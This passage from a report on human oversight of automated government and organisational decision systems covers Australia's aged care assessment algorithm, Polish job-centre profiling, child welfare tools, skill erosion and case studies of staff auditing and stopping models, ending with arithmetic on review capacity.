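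This is a serious argument, since many separate organisations carry out the assessments, and some might override often and others hardly ever. The Australian National Audit Office's page *Aged care single assessment system* puts the organisations' five-year contracts at A$1.5 billion. Places are also limited, so a generous override for one person may lengthen somebody else's wait. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

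But Rae also called the assessment "the subjective piece" of the process. If two assessors would describe the same man differently, the same rules can give him different funding levels, much as happened with the housing survey in Los Angeles. The department also did not check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays The Guardian's account of the Ombudsman's report. Such checks matter more when assessors can exercise judgement only through the answers they enter.

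Rae also credited the reforms with shorter waits, saying the median was now under a month. The audit office reported an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, shortly before the override was removed. These figures can't be compared directly, because a few very long waits raise an average much more than a median. Removing the override was also only one of several changes. Rae denied that the aim was to save money.

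### What is known about errors

Nobody has published an error rate for the tool. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Single Assessment System (SAS) quarterly needs assessment data report* (2026) covers the number of assessments and how long they took. The Ombudsman's investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or measure how often they were wrong. To estimate an error rate, experienced clinicians could assess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's results. Someone would then have to find out whether the care those people received was enough.

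Records of overrides from before November 2025 would be the next best evidence. Rae said in July that the department had been looking at historical data on how assessors had operated, but the released documents contain no figures for how often assessors disagreed with the tool. If assessors raised levels far more often than they lowered them, either the algorithm was too strict or the assessors were too generous, and reviewing a sample of cases could help show which.

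Individual cases mostly concern waiting times. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint, included in the Ombudsman's report, from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. In June 2026, the government gave urgent priority for home care to people with motor neurone disease, which can worsen very quickly. Rae said he was not satisfied with how the tool set priorities and ordered a three-month review. This is good evidence that the priority rules had failed at least one group, but weak evidence about the funding levels.

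Critics of the funding levels rely more on how the algorithm was built. According to the Hindustan Times article, experts estimated how much support people would need from their answers. A better method would have been to check which services produced good outcomes for people with different needs, but there is no public evidence that anyone did this. The article also argues that errors in the 11 instruments compound when the tool combines them, though they could also partly cancel out. It is plausible that the algorithm sets funding lower than experts would, but this has not been tested.

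Requests for review are the only substantial numbers. Aged Care Guide reports 989 under the new system, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Part of the rise may be due to publicity, and part to the loss of the override, because an assessor can no longer settle a disagreement before the decision. By early June, the department had finalised 606 requests. It had changed or set aside 132 decisions and confirmed 92, while 215 people had withdrawn and 102 requests had no legal standing. (The published outcomes leave 65 requests unexplained.)

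The department changed the decision in 22% of all finalised requests, or 59% of the 224 in which it either confirmed or changed the decision. Neither percentage is an error rate, because people who ask for a review have reason to think something is wrong.

Rae preferred a different figure, that only about half of one per cent of assessments went to review, but this isn't an error rate either. People must apply in writing within 28 days, and many don't know why they received their level. If the reviewer has to apply the same rules, a review also offers little to someone whose answers were correct. These are the people an override would help, and a low number of reviews doesn't show that there are few of them.

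### An investigation, a bill and an escalation route

In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care", according to Egan's *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (2026). The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April. It initially covered complaints about the tool but not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026). The patient organisation MND Australia called for a wider inquiry in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026). Two Australian Human Rights Commission commissioners called for human oversight and accessible review in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026).

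By early July, the Senate was close to voting on a private member's bill to let people intervene in the tool's results. The government announced its own escalation route, which Rae explained on 2 July in *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026). If a delegate is satisfied that the answers are right but thinks the level the tool produced does not meet the person's needs, the delegate can refer the case to the Secretary, the head of the department, who has discretion to decide differently.

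This would deal with the second version of the stroke patient's case, which correcting the answers cannot do. But the delegate still could not change the level, and the patient would have to wait while somebody further from the case decided. Rae expected few referrals. His interviewer objected that he could not know this before the government had decided what would justify a referral. In the March quarter, assessors completed more than 130,000 assessments. If delegates referred only 1% of them, the Secretary's office would receive about 1,300 cases a quarter, or 20 every working day.

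The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his report on 26 October and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his opinion that the department had misunderstood, and might still misunderstand, important parts of its own legal rules. A year earlier, the department had assured assessment organisations that its restriction on overrides rested on "clear legal guidance". Orange City Life also reports that many of the algorithm's results were inappropriate, but the investigation did not measure this.

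Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". A departmental official had written in October 2025 that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are defensible because people can inspect a set of rules and equations, but only if they have them, and the department did not publish information about the funding algorithm until 6 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman welcomed the publication but said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use the information to reproduce a result.

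He recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to it, and pointed to the escalation route. In November, a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics.

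At the end of 2026, a delegate who thought that correct answers had produced the wrong level still had no way to act on it. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. An independent review of both the funding and priority algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

### Disability support plans

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities, may face the same question. It is moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after a needs assessment, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

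The scheme already used algorithms in a more limited role. In 2023, iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* reported that software produced a "typical support package" from a person's age, disability and level of function. Staff could modify the package if it did not suit the person, and a delegate had to approve the plan. The previous government had tried to go further with a tool that sorted people into 400 "personas" and assigned their budgets accordingly. It abandoned the tool in July 2021 after disability groups objected that the personas did not capture how much people's needs differed.

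Bill Shorten, the minister responsible for the NDIS in 2023, promised that automation would not replace manual approval or prevent changes to a plan. Aged care assessors were given a similar assurance in May 2025, but it no longer applied within six months. Aged care delegates still approve every decision even though assessors can no longer change the result, so manual approval alone would not keep Shorten's promise. NDIS staff would also need the power to change a budget when all the answers behind it are correct.

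## Fieldwork with caseworkers and other staff who use automated systems

From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups. Job counsellors could override the result, a power that Australian aged care assessors lost in 2025, but by 2015 the counsellors had changed only 0.58% of the profiles. Yet researchers who interviewed counsellors found that they were critical of the algorithm and influenced its results in ways that would not appear in a log of overrides.

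### Polish job counsellors

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) uses a mixed-methods study of this algorithm to examine what allows frontline staff to oversee ADM. Earlier research had concentrated on cognitive limits such as automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence, either by following its advice or by missing what it doesn't flag. Sztandar-Sztanderska looks beyond individual psychology and identifies factors of four kinds, in policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Two earlier studies of the algorithm, written with Marianna Zieleńska, help show what these factors mean in a job centre.

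*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) describes how the profiling worked. The algorithm scored each person on 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records. A counsellor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked answers on a list that the unemployed person could not see. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of training and other help. Profile I, for those with the best prospects, gave access to less. About a third of people were assigned to profile III, which shut them out of the regular programmes. They had no right of appeal, and according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* they could not demand human intervention either. The counsellor was therefore the main safeguard against a wrong profile.

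Counsellors could override the software as a safeguard, but policy made this awkward. They had to type in a justification for each override, and a green on-screen warning reminded them that the system registered every change. Ministry officials could inspect these changes. Counsellors did not have to explain accepting the software's result. The ministry's handbook also allowed them to override a profile if the person's attitude did not match their answers, so some of the few overrides may have been attempts to catch cheats rather than to correct the algorithm.

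The way the work was organised left counsellors little time for doubts. In 2014, there were on average 234 unemployed people for every counsellor. According to ministry statistics, the average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. The next year, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Many took place in shared offices, where people may not want to mention an illness or a criminal record. Managers also influenced counsellors' work. One told staff to use an exception in the law to give extra help to the most employable people, because the office received bonuses for good employment figures.

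Professionalism is harder to define. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and treated responsibility for decisions as something on which individual counsellors differed. A counsellor who regards the profile as her own judgement has a reason to correct it, which one who regards it as the computer's may lack. Profile III could also be convenient for counsellors. One quoted in the 2018 study called it "a big plus" that she did not have to look after people in that profile, because she had more time for those she could help.

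The technology's list of answers did not fit people's lives. One question was about what made it hard for the person to take up work. Its 22 possible answers did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although unemployed people kept mentioning both.

When a homeless man's problem was not on the list, Polish counsellors found ways around it. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if employers wanted an address, and a lack of job-seeking skills if the problem was hygiene. Another approach was to keep asking questions until the man mentioned a problem that was on the list. Counsellors could also make sure that he ended up in profile III, regardless of his other answers. An Australian aged care assessor could adjust an answer in much the same way, but the Polish counsellors told interviewers that they did it.

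These counsellors noticed that the standard treatment did not fit and acted on it, which is most of what mindful involvement requires. But putting a homeless man in profile III cut him off from nearly all the available help. The counsellor may have meant it kindly, since it also freed him from the duty to look for work. The man could not object because he could not see what she had ticked and might not have known that she was profiling him.

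Counsellors also made errors of their own because they were rushed. Some skipped questions because they thought they knew the answers. If someone had refused several jobs, a counsellor might conclude that he lacked motivation without asking why he had refused them. Some answers were conditional. A woman might be willing to commute for three hours a day if the pay was good enough, and the counsellor had a few seconds to decide whether that counted as a yes.

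### What the override figure leaves out

Counsellors knew how to override the software but rarely did. Almost half (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, while the override rate was 0.58%. These figures are compatible. If each counsellor had profiled about 234 people, the average caseload, that rate would come to between one and two changes each, or just under three for each counsellor who had ever made one.

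The override rate does not show what share of errors counsellors noticed. Suppose they changed 580 of 100,000 profiles and, generously, that every change corrected a real error. They would have corrected 58% of the errors if 1,000 profiles were wrong, but only 2.9% if 20,000 were. They may also have noticed errors but left them alone because they had to justify every change.

Researchers can't tell from interviews which of these is closer to the truth. They can learn about a practice that the log doesn't show, such as ticking "too much competition" for a homeless man, and the reasons behind it. To count errors, they would also need to know the right result for each case, and fieldworkers seldom do. In Poland even the right result is unclear, because the law did not define who belonged in which profile. Only the algorithm determined that, and the ministry refused to disclose how it worked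 until a court ruled against the ministry in 2016.

### Repair work in a child welfare agency

Software can also create work for the people who remain. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, call some of it "repair work", meaning the extra labour of restoring a decision or an administrative process that an algorithm has disrupted. They did a two-year ethnography at a private non-profit agency in Wisconsin that the state contracts to provide child welfare services. Saxena observed 80 meetings about children in the agency's care, and the researchers interviewed 20 staff.

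The state required the agency to use an algorithm based on CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths), an assessment with 104 items. CANS is primarily a communication tool that gives the people working on a case a shared description of the child's needs. The algorithm turns the same answers into a recommended level of foster care, from 1 to 5, and a payment for the foster parents. A caseworker who records that a child is coping better may therefore also change where the child lives and how much the foster parents are paid.

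Sixteen of the 20 interviewees said they had to use the placement CANS recommended, although they thought children were more likely to settle with relatives than in the more restrictive care it tended to suggest. The algorithm also did not account for the shortage of foster homes. If it recommends a level 4 home for a nine-year-old boy and none is free, someone has to phone around for an alternative, explain the departure from the recommendation and make sure the payment still goes through.

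Staff had to fit this work into jobs that were already difficult. Case managers at the agency each handled about 20 cases, and most left within two years. They also worked to a deadline, because federal law requires the state to move to end parents' legal rights once a child has spent 15 of the last 22 months in foster care. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on welfare automation, similarly reports that caseworkers regularly have to adapt their work to new systems while their tasks and responsibilities shift.

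Repair work is evidence against the idea that staff passively accept whatever the computer produces. It may also hide a bad tool's faults. If caseworkers find a bed for every child whose recommended placement does not exist, managers may think the system places children successfully, and nobody will have much reason to fix the algorithm. An agency can just as easily overlook the time staff spend on repairs when it calculates what the software has saved.

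The staff thought of CANS as an assessment, a familiar part of social work, rather than as an algorithm, and did not connect its automated parts with the frustrations they had every week. Saxena and Guha learned this by sitting in on meetings, noting what annoyed people and asking about it afterwards. A survey asking whether staff trusted algorithms would probably have missed most of it.

Staff were much happier with 7ei (Seven Essential Ingredients), a simple tool the agency had developed to plan services for traumatised children. Fifteen of the 20 interviewees said the agency's decisions started from it. Saxena and Guha credit it with better outcomes for families, and attribute its success partly to how heavily the agency invested in the conditions for using it properly. An agency that copied the tool without that investment might benefit much less. The staff were also judging their own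 employer's tool, and the study had no second agency for comparison.

The interviewees were not typical of the people who do this work. Because case managers left their jobs so quickly, the researchers concentrated on experienced staff, and only two of the 20 interviewees were case managers. Supervisors and consultants with 10 or 20 years of experience probably know better than a newcomer how to work around a bad recommendation. A first-year case manager might follow it, or not realise that anything needs repairing.

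### Combining a score with judgement

Staff may also use a tool's result as one piece of evidence among several. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, calls this "artificing". She conducted in-depth interviews with practitioners who used three decision tools, one in the United States and two in the United Kingdom. One applied fixed rules and the others used artificial intelligence. Artificing was the most common response, followed by ignoring the tool, and deferring to it was rare.

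This conflicts with the Polish figures less directly than it seems to. A counsellor who chooses the answers carefully and then accepts the profile has combined her judgement with the tool, but the log shows only that she followed the computer. The settings also differ. Staff can ignore a tool only if their managers let them, and an Australian aged care delegate who ignored the assessment tool could not approve any funding level.

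A more serious reason to doubt that deference is as rare as Snow's interviewees suggest is that people may not know when the software has swayed their judgement. A caseworker who glances at a high risk score and then becomes concerned about the family will sincerely tell an interviewer that she made up her own mind.

Snow found five conditions that seemed to influence how people used the tools: how well they understood the tool, how they regarded human judgement, whether they saw value in the tool, whether they had opportunities to modify it, and whether it behaved as they expected. Understanding the tool and being able to modify it overlap with the information and authority that mindful involvement requires. The other three are largely about attitudes. Time is not on the list, although it looks like one of the main constraints in the Polish job centres. A counsellor with 20 seconds for a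 question can understand the tool and still have no chance to challenge its result.

Staff sometimes have to work out for themselves how a tool behaves. Saxena and Guha describe earlier research by Kawakami and colleagues on call screeners, who decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. The screeners received very little information about their risk-scoring tool and found it unreliable, so they made a collaborative game of learning more about it, though their employer could have explained it to them.

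Even staff who understand a score may not know how much weight to give it. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research on a child welfare risk assessment whose developers intended staff to use it together with their clinical judgement but never explained how. One of the researchers, Feely, says the tool produces "a hard number", which does not fit easily with the qualitative information social workers are used to weighing. If the tool rates a family 7 and the caseworker has just had a reassuring visit, there is no agreed way to combine the two. She found that, without guidance, workers' organisations strongly influenced how they applied the tool.

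What caseworkers say to each other while they are deciding is better evidence than an interview. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses verbatim transcripts of such discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but took note of very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm overemphasised the past and particular risk factors.

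Ignoring the middle scores may be quite sensible, because a middling score tells a caseworker little that she didn't already know. The attention to extreme scores is more worrying, since a wrong score at either end could have a large effect. The caseworkers' objection to historical data could be a good reason to disagree. A mother's drug conviction from 12 years ago may mean nothing now. But it could also serve as a ready-made excuse for rejecting any inconvenient score, and a transcript alone won't show which it was. (Decision records from child welfare, where researchers knew that some of the scores were faulty, allow a more direct test.)

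### How an accounting firm lost a skill

Caseworkers can combine a score with their own judgement only while they still have the skill to judge. The most detailed account in this report of how people lose that skill comes from outside public administration. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues did an in-depth case study of the accounting firm whose staff could no longer perform one of their own processes, and used it to model skill erosion as a causal loop.

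The loop begins when people rely on software that usually works. Because the results are good, staff stop thinking about how the software produces them. One accountant told the researchers that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Managers also become complacent and assume somebody still understands the process.

Complacency then makes staff less mindful. They become less aware of what the software is doing, do less to maintain their own competence, and check the output less carefully. Over time they lose the ability to do the task by hand, so they depend on the software even more, which further reduces their practice and their ability to check it.

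In system dynamics, the method behind the model, a link is positive if an increase in one thing increases the next, and negative if it decreases it. More reliance leads to more complacency (positive), more complacency to less mindfulness (negative), more mindfulness to more skill (positive), and more skill to less reliance (negative). A loop with an even number of negative links reinforces any change. This loop has two, so a small increase in reliance can grow. Regular practice could also start the loop in the other direction, with more skill leading to less reliance. The signs give only the direction of each effect, not how many months or years a firm has before the skill is gone.

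The accountants' loss of skill stayed hidden because the software kept doing the work. The accounts they produced reflected both their work and the software's, so the results could stay good while the accountants' contribution shrank to almost nothing. Careful checking might have revealed the problem, but their checking had weakened too. Skill erosion also includes skills that people never develop. A new employee who has never done the calculation by hand looks as productive as a colleague who could once do it easily.

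The loss became apparent only because the firm switched to a less automated program. If the old program had instead started making subtle errors, the accountants might have kept approving its results.

People can still know the rules after losing the ability to apply them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues distinguish declarative knowledge, such as definitions and rules, from procedural knowledge of how to carry out a task. A benefits caseworker might still pass a written test on how earnings reduce a benefit, yet not know what to do with three payslips, a late payment and an employer that has changed its name.

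Losing a skill becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work that they no longer understand well enough to take over. An official who has to sign benefit decisions is in that position, whether or not the software has ever failed. Some other skills are not worth saving, because practising obsolete skills takes time from learning useful ones. For example, few people who drive automatic cars need to know how to change gears by hand.

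Rinta-Kahila and colleagues checked their model with professional accountants, which makes it more credible as a description of accounting, but they studied only one firm, so their study cannot establish how common the loop is. The loop does fit older research. Bainbridge predicted a similar loss of skill in automated factories, and studies of auditors found that they were most likely to rely on decision software when the task was complex and the program was familiar and suited the way they thought. Good software may therefore erode skills faster than bad software. If so, an agency should worry about its caseworkers' skills even when its system seems to be working well.

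### Checks spread across a hospital routine

Lichtner and colleagues also worked outside public administration, studying hospital work in which many people handle the same information. They interviewed pharmacists, nurses, doctors and patients at a large British hospital, observed eight wards and the pharmacy stores and dispensaries, and read the hospital's medication policies. The electronic prescribing system was supposed to standardise the work and prevent errors, but the hospital also needed staff to notice when the system was wrong.

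Experience, which helps a nurse to recognise an unusual dose, can also lead her to see what she expects to see. A reliable program gives staff better information and less reason to question it. Lichtner and colleagues cite an argument by Butler and Gray that unreliable systems can make an organisation's performance more reliable, because people who distrust the screen look for a second source. (This is hardly a reason to buy bad software, though it may be a reason to tell staff what a good program gets wrong.)

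Dividing the work has the same double effect. A pharmacist may know more about doses than the nurse, while the nurse can see the patient, so together they can catch errors that neither would catch alone. But people also left the questioning to one another. A doctor might leave a doubtful dose for the pharmacist to question, while the pharmacist assumes the doctor had a reason for it.

Suppose a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse check each dose, and their misses are statistically independent. If each catches 70% of wrong doses, 2.7% of the errors (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) get past all three. If each relies on the other two and catches only 30%, 34.3% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) get through. A single person who caught 70% would miss 30%, slightly fewer than the three together.

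It is optimistic to assume that the checkers miss errors independently. If the screen shows the wrong weight for a child, the pharmacist and the nurse may both use it and conclude that the dose is right. Three benefits officials who could see only the café worker's annual total of $26,000 would likewise all have the same reason to approve her false debt. Adding one official who had her payslips would be more useful than adding ten more without them.

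## Organisations that kept staff involved

The Danish Business Authority, an agency of about 700 people, runs Denmark's register of some 809,000 companies. In 2017 it set up a laboratory to build machine-learning models, largely because it had more and more documents to process. Caseworkers still make the decisions. They also propose most of the projects, help the data scientists build the models, and are responsible for the models working correctly in use.

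Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, describe eight of these projects and explain the agency's approach with an idea from factories. A robot arm may not recognise a person who walks into its path, so the factory marks out the area the arm can reach and keeps everyone out of it. In terms of requisite variety, the factory reduces the number of situations the robot has to deal with instead of giving it more responses. The Danish agency did much the same by limiting which cases its models handle, what data they receive and learn from, and what their output can do.

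### Limits on a model that looks for signatures

Danish law requires a signature on the document that establishes a company. When somebody submits an image of this document, a filter first checks that the image shows a document. A neural network then estimates the probabilities of a handwritten signature, a digital signature and no signature. The system marks the document as signed or unsigned. If a caseworker looks at the document and finds no signature, she refuses to register the company.

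The agency added the filter after an outside evaluator gave the model a picture of a wooden toy animal and the model classified it as a signed document. The model had learned only from scans and photographs of documents, and none of its three outputs meant "this is not a document". The filter limits the model's scope by keeping such images away from it. Newer models that can describe a picture would probably recognise the toy, but they too can receive cases that nobody anticipated when setting them up.

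Limits on input concern the quality of the material a system receives. The agency had more trouble with input quality in another project, which uses software to read identity documents. People photographed their passports in bad light and at odd angles, and the software misread them until the laboratory found a way to rotate the images.

The signature model's output is also limited, because it cannot refuse a company. This makes it acceptable to use a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow. If the founder rings to ask what was wrong, the caseworker can answer that she looked at the document and it had no signature, without having to explain the network.

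The fourth limit is on training data. The agency does not use models that keep learning from incoming cases, because nobody would have checked that data. Data scientists and caseworkers regularly discuss how well a model is performing and retrain it when necessary. This takes time, but one caseworker said that helping to train a model had made him understand it much better. Caseworkers also know when old cases have stopped being a good guide. One recalled a wave of fraud by bakeries and said that looking for bakeries no longer made sense because the fraudsters had moved on to flowers and computers.

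Asatiani and colleagues give no figures for how many errors the caseworkers catch, but they report that caseworkers once found a model's output useless and "muted" it, switching it off for their own work. The laboratory then took the model down and retrained it. This is a clear example of staff detecting a faulty model and being able to act on it. The toy animal case is a weaker example because an outsider found that fault by testing.

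It is less clear what happens when the signature model marks an unsigned document as signed. Asatiani and colleagues write that a caseworker always verifies what a model suggests, but a caseworker's description of the routine leaves open whether staff check the documents marked as signed. If they check only those marked as unsigned, they will correct every false alarm but miss every unsigned document that the model marked as signed.

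Checking for a signature is also unusually easy. Another Danish model estimates the probability that somebody will use a newly registered company for fraud, and a caseworker can't determine that by looking at the screen. For some models, caseworkers can at least choose the threshold above which a case needs attention. If 40 of 1,000 new companies score above 0.8 and 200 score above 0.5, a caseworker who can examine 24 a day needs less than two days for the first group and more than eight for the second. A lower threshold will catch more fraud, but an overworked team has a reason to raise the threshold. In a benefits agency, checking whether a claimant has attached a payslip is like checking for a signature, but deciding whether she hid her earnings is much more like looking for company fraud.

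The evidence comes mainly from people who built the system. The researchers interviewed everyone in the laboratory but only two of the agency's caseworkers. The agency also half funded the position of one of the researchers, a doctoral student. A team leader told them that in court the agency only has to present the human's decision, although it also wanted to be able to explain the models. An agency that cared less about explanation could meet the same requirement with nominal human involvement.

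### Experts who supervise the rules

Salovaara and colleagues report that the malware-protection company F-Secure, which had about 950 employees, identified and acted on more than a million threats on a typical day. Staff could not have checked each decision, so software blocked dangerous websites and files by itself, and staff supervised the rules it followed.

The program ran on each customer's computer and compared websites and files with its detection rules. The product also included another company's scanner. That company collected its own malware samples, so its scanner was less likely to miss the same malware.

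At F-Secure, analysts in a response unit worked in shifts, answering customers who reported a problem and correcting the rules. If the first team could not solve a problem within an hour or two, it passed it to a more expert team, and the hardest problems went to a separate research unit. F-Secure escalated difficult cases so that people under less time pressure could handle them, whereas many organisations escalate cases to get a quicker decision.

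The research unit also looked for threats that neither the software nor any customer had reported. It set up vulnerable servers to attract attacks, exchanged samples with competitors and followed news of security holes. This work was F-Secure's main protection against the frame problem, because software cannot report a kind of attack it has no rule for. It also helped keep the analysts from getting stuck in a routine of fixing past faults.

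New rules could do damage too, so F-Secure tested them for conflicts before release. Analysts sometimes published a rule in a trial mode that reported what it found without blocking anything. A benefits agency could similarly run a new debt calculation for a month without sending any letters, and have caseworkers check a sample of the results.

The errors staff described were mostly false alarms. In one case, a faulty rule affected 70 to 80 customers, which an analyst considered a lot. In another, old rules were blocking safe websites but also many dangerous ones. The analysts collected all the addresses the rules covered and found that few of their customers visited them. They then had to decide whether to remove the rules and rely on the product's other protections while they worked on better rules.

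Analysts also watched a live map of the most common detections. If a new detection jumped to the top, there was either a huge outbreak or a false alarm, and somebody had to find out which. If Centrelink had had a similar habit when Robodebt's letters jumped to 20,000 a week, somebody might have asked whether so many people really owed money.

After the most serious problems, staff had to analyse the cause and change the rules to prevent a recurrence. When asked how the response unit learned from this, one interviewee said its analysts didn't need to. That makes sense as long as the new rule works, but the front-line analysts may never learn to recognise the problem themselves, which is how skill erosion can start.

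Salovaara and colleagues collected 13 detailed accounts of difficult problems, found records for eight of them, and watched two analysts for half a day each. F-Secure did not share its performance figures, although an outside testing organisation rated its protection the best on the market for five years in the 2010s. This rating is good evidence that the product worked but much weaker evidence for this way of organising staff, since competing firms presumably had analysts as well.

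F-Secure also had two advantages over a benefits agency. A customer who cannot open a safe website notices immediately and has good reason to complain, whereas someone wrongly told they owe money may believe it. F-Secure could rewrite its own rules within a day, while a benefits agency has to follow the law.

### Auditing and altering an algorithm

Staff can also check an algorithm by working out the right answers independently. Grønsund and Aanestad (2020), in *Augmenting the algorithm*, followed an organisation in the international maritime trade for two years as it introduced an algorithm for analysing data and making predictions. The people who had done this work used some of their expertise in two new kinds of work, which Grønsund and Aanestad call auditing and altering, rather than simply being replaced.

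In auditing, staff produce a "ground truth", a set of answers reliable enough to judge the algorithm by, and compare the algorithm's output with it. In altering, they change the algorithm or the way the organisation collects its data. The organisation rearranged the division of labour several times.

Suppose an algorithm predicts where tankers will unload. An auditor uses other records to work out the destinations of fifty ships and finds that the algorithm is often wrong about ships that stop to refuel. Her colleagues might be able to correct this by changing the algorithm, but if the data look the same whether a ship is refuelling or unloading, they will have to collect different data.

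Robodebt needed different data too, because no formula could have recovered fortnightly earnings from an annual total.

Auditing is more demanding than ordinary review, in which a person sees the software's answer and considers whether it looks right. A reviewer who sees only the café worker's debt and annual income may find nothing wrong. An auditor has to establish what the worker earned each fortnight, which exposes the error even without any prior suspicion. The auditor's findings can still be wrong, especially if they rely on the same faulty records as the algorithm.

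### Design choices the organisations share

These organisations suggest five choices for managers who want to keep staff involved: sending unusual cases to people, checking some of the cases the software treats as normal, keeping staff in practice, letting them stop the system, and returning their corrections to its designers. The evidence for these choices is suggestive at best. The researchers chose the Danish agency partly because it had advanced AI skills and was committed to explaining its models, and they chose F-Secure as a leading company in its field. A study of successful organisations cannot show how many others did the same things and failed. Two of the three organisations are private firms, and most reports of success come from people who worked there.

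Sending unusual cases to people is the best documented of the five. F-Secure escalated them, and at the Danish agency, data scientists passed cases to caseworkers when it was hard to tell whether a model was right. Software can also allow for unusual cases without involving staff. The Danish system for filing annual reports has about 160 rules. Some stop a company from filing until it has corrected an error. Others only trigger a warning that most people do it differently, and the company can continue if it is sure. Robodebt's website gave people no comparable warning before it averaged their income.

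Staff also need to check cases that nothing has marked as unusual, because the software will not flag an error that its designers did not foresee. The maritime organisation's audits come closest to this. F-Secure's research unit had a similar purpose, although it searched for new threats where it expected to find them instead of sampling at random. With random sampling, nobody needs to guess where the errors are.

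Saving staff from routine work conflicts with keeping them in practice. Based on F-Secure and an accounting firm, Asatiani, Penttinen and colleagues (2019) recommend in *Implementation of Automation as Distributed Cognition in Knowledge Work Organizations* that software do the routine parts of a task and people do the parts that need thought. But they warn that people may build expertise by doing routine tasks carefully, so taking those tasks away could stop them from acquiring it. Giving staff a random sample of ordinary cases would help here too, since a new caseworker needs to see many ordinary cases before she can recognise an odd one. None of these studies measured whether staff kept their skills over the years.

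The power to stop a system is different from the power to override a result, because a caseworker who overrides a false debt helps one person while the software goes on producing others like it. The Danish caseworkers could ignore a recommendation, move a threshold or mute the whole model, and a team leader thought the last two options had done a lot to make staff accept the technology. Stopping a model sends all its work back to people, so the power is of little use if the agency no longer has enough staff to do that work.

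What the software can do before anyone stops it also matters. In 2019, Asatiani and colleagues advised managers to be more cautious about letting software act than about letting it gather and analyse information. At Centrelink, most of the damage came when the software could turn a mismatch into a debt. F-Secure let its software act because it had to block attacks immediately, but its analysts monitored the rules all the time.

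Corrections reach the designers most easily when few people stand between them and the staff who find the errors. At F-Secure, an analyst who found a bad rule could often fix it. Danish caseworkers talked regularly to the data scientists, although outside consultants maintained the models once they were in use. The Danish agency also preferred many small, loosely connected models to one large system. A mistake in one model was therefore less likely to spread to others, and its source was probably easier to find. In the Dutch arrangement, by contrast, one agency's income figure feeds into many other agencies' decisions.

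### How many cases a person can review

All of this takes time, which managers can estimate. A caseworker who has six hours a day for reviews and needs 15 minutes per case can review 24 cases a day. If her manager assigns her 120, she has three minutes for each, which may be enough to read the result but not to compare it with the file.

| Arrangement for 120 cases a day | Caseworkers | Minutes per review | Cases nobody reviews |
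|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case properly | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Review every case quickly | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Review 14 unusual cases and 10 random ones | 1 | 15 | 96 |

The second arrangement may be the worst in practice, although it looks safer than the third because somebody has approved every case. In three minutes, the caseworker can do little except agree with the software. The third at least makes clear that nobody has looked at the 96 cases. But if an unreviewed case can lead to a debt or the loss of a benefit, the agency may have no good alternative to hiring five people or processing fewer cases. At 15 minutes each, reviewing Robodebt's 20,000 letters a week would have needed 167 caseworkers, not counting time spent phoning employers.

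The random reviews can reveal a problem surprisingly soon. Ten a day come to 300 in 30 working days. Suppose that an unforeseen error affects a share p of the cases that the software treats as normal, and that a reviewer recognises it with probability d. The chance that n random reviews will all miss it is

(1 − p·d)ⁿ.

If the error affects 1% of these cases and reviewers always recognise it, the chance of missing it in 300 reviews is about 5%. If they recognise it only half the time, the chance rises to 22%. Finding no errors therefore does not prove that the software is accurate, particularly if reviewers lack the evidence needed to recognise the error.

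The agency could instead spend the same time on fewer, more thorough checks. If obtaining and reading somebody's payslips takes an hour, the caseworker can check 75 people in the time that 300 quick reviews would take. Even if she recognises every error she meets, she has a 47% chance of missing this one altogether. Quick reviews are better only if reviewers recognise the error more than about a quarter of the time. A reviewer who sees only an annual total will hardly ever recognise a false averaged debt, so for that kind of error the agency would do better to check 75 people's payslips.

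## Experiments and decision records on error detection

Researchers studying a real agency can rarely measure what share of errors its staff detect, because they seldom know which results were wrong. They sometimes can, for example when somebody later discovers a fault and can trace it through the old cases. In laboratory experiments, researchers can plant the errors themselves.

### Student pilots with a faulty aid

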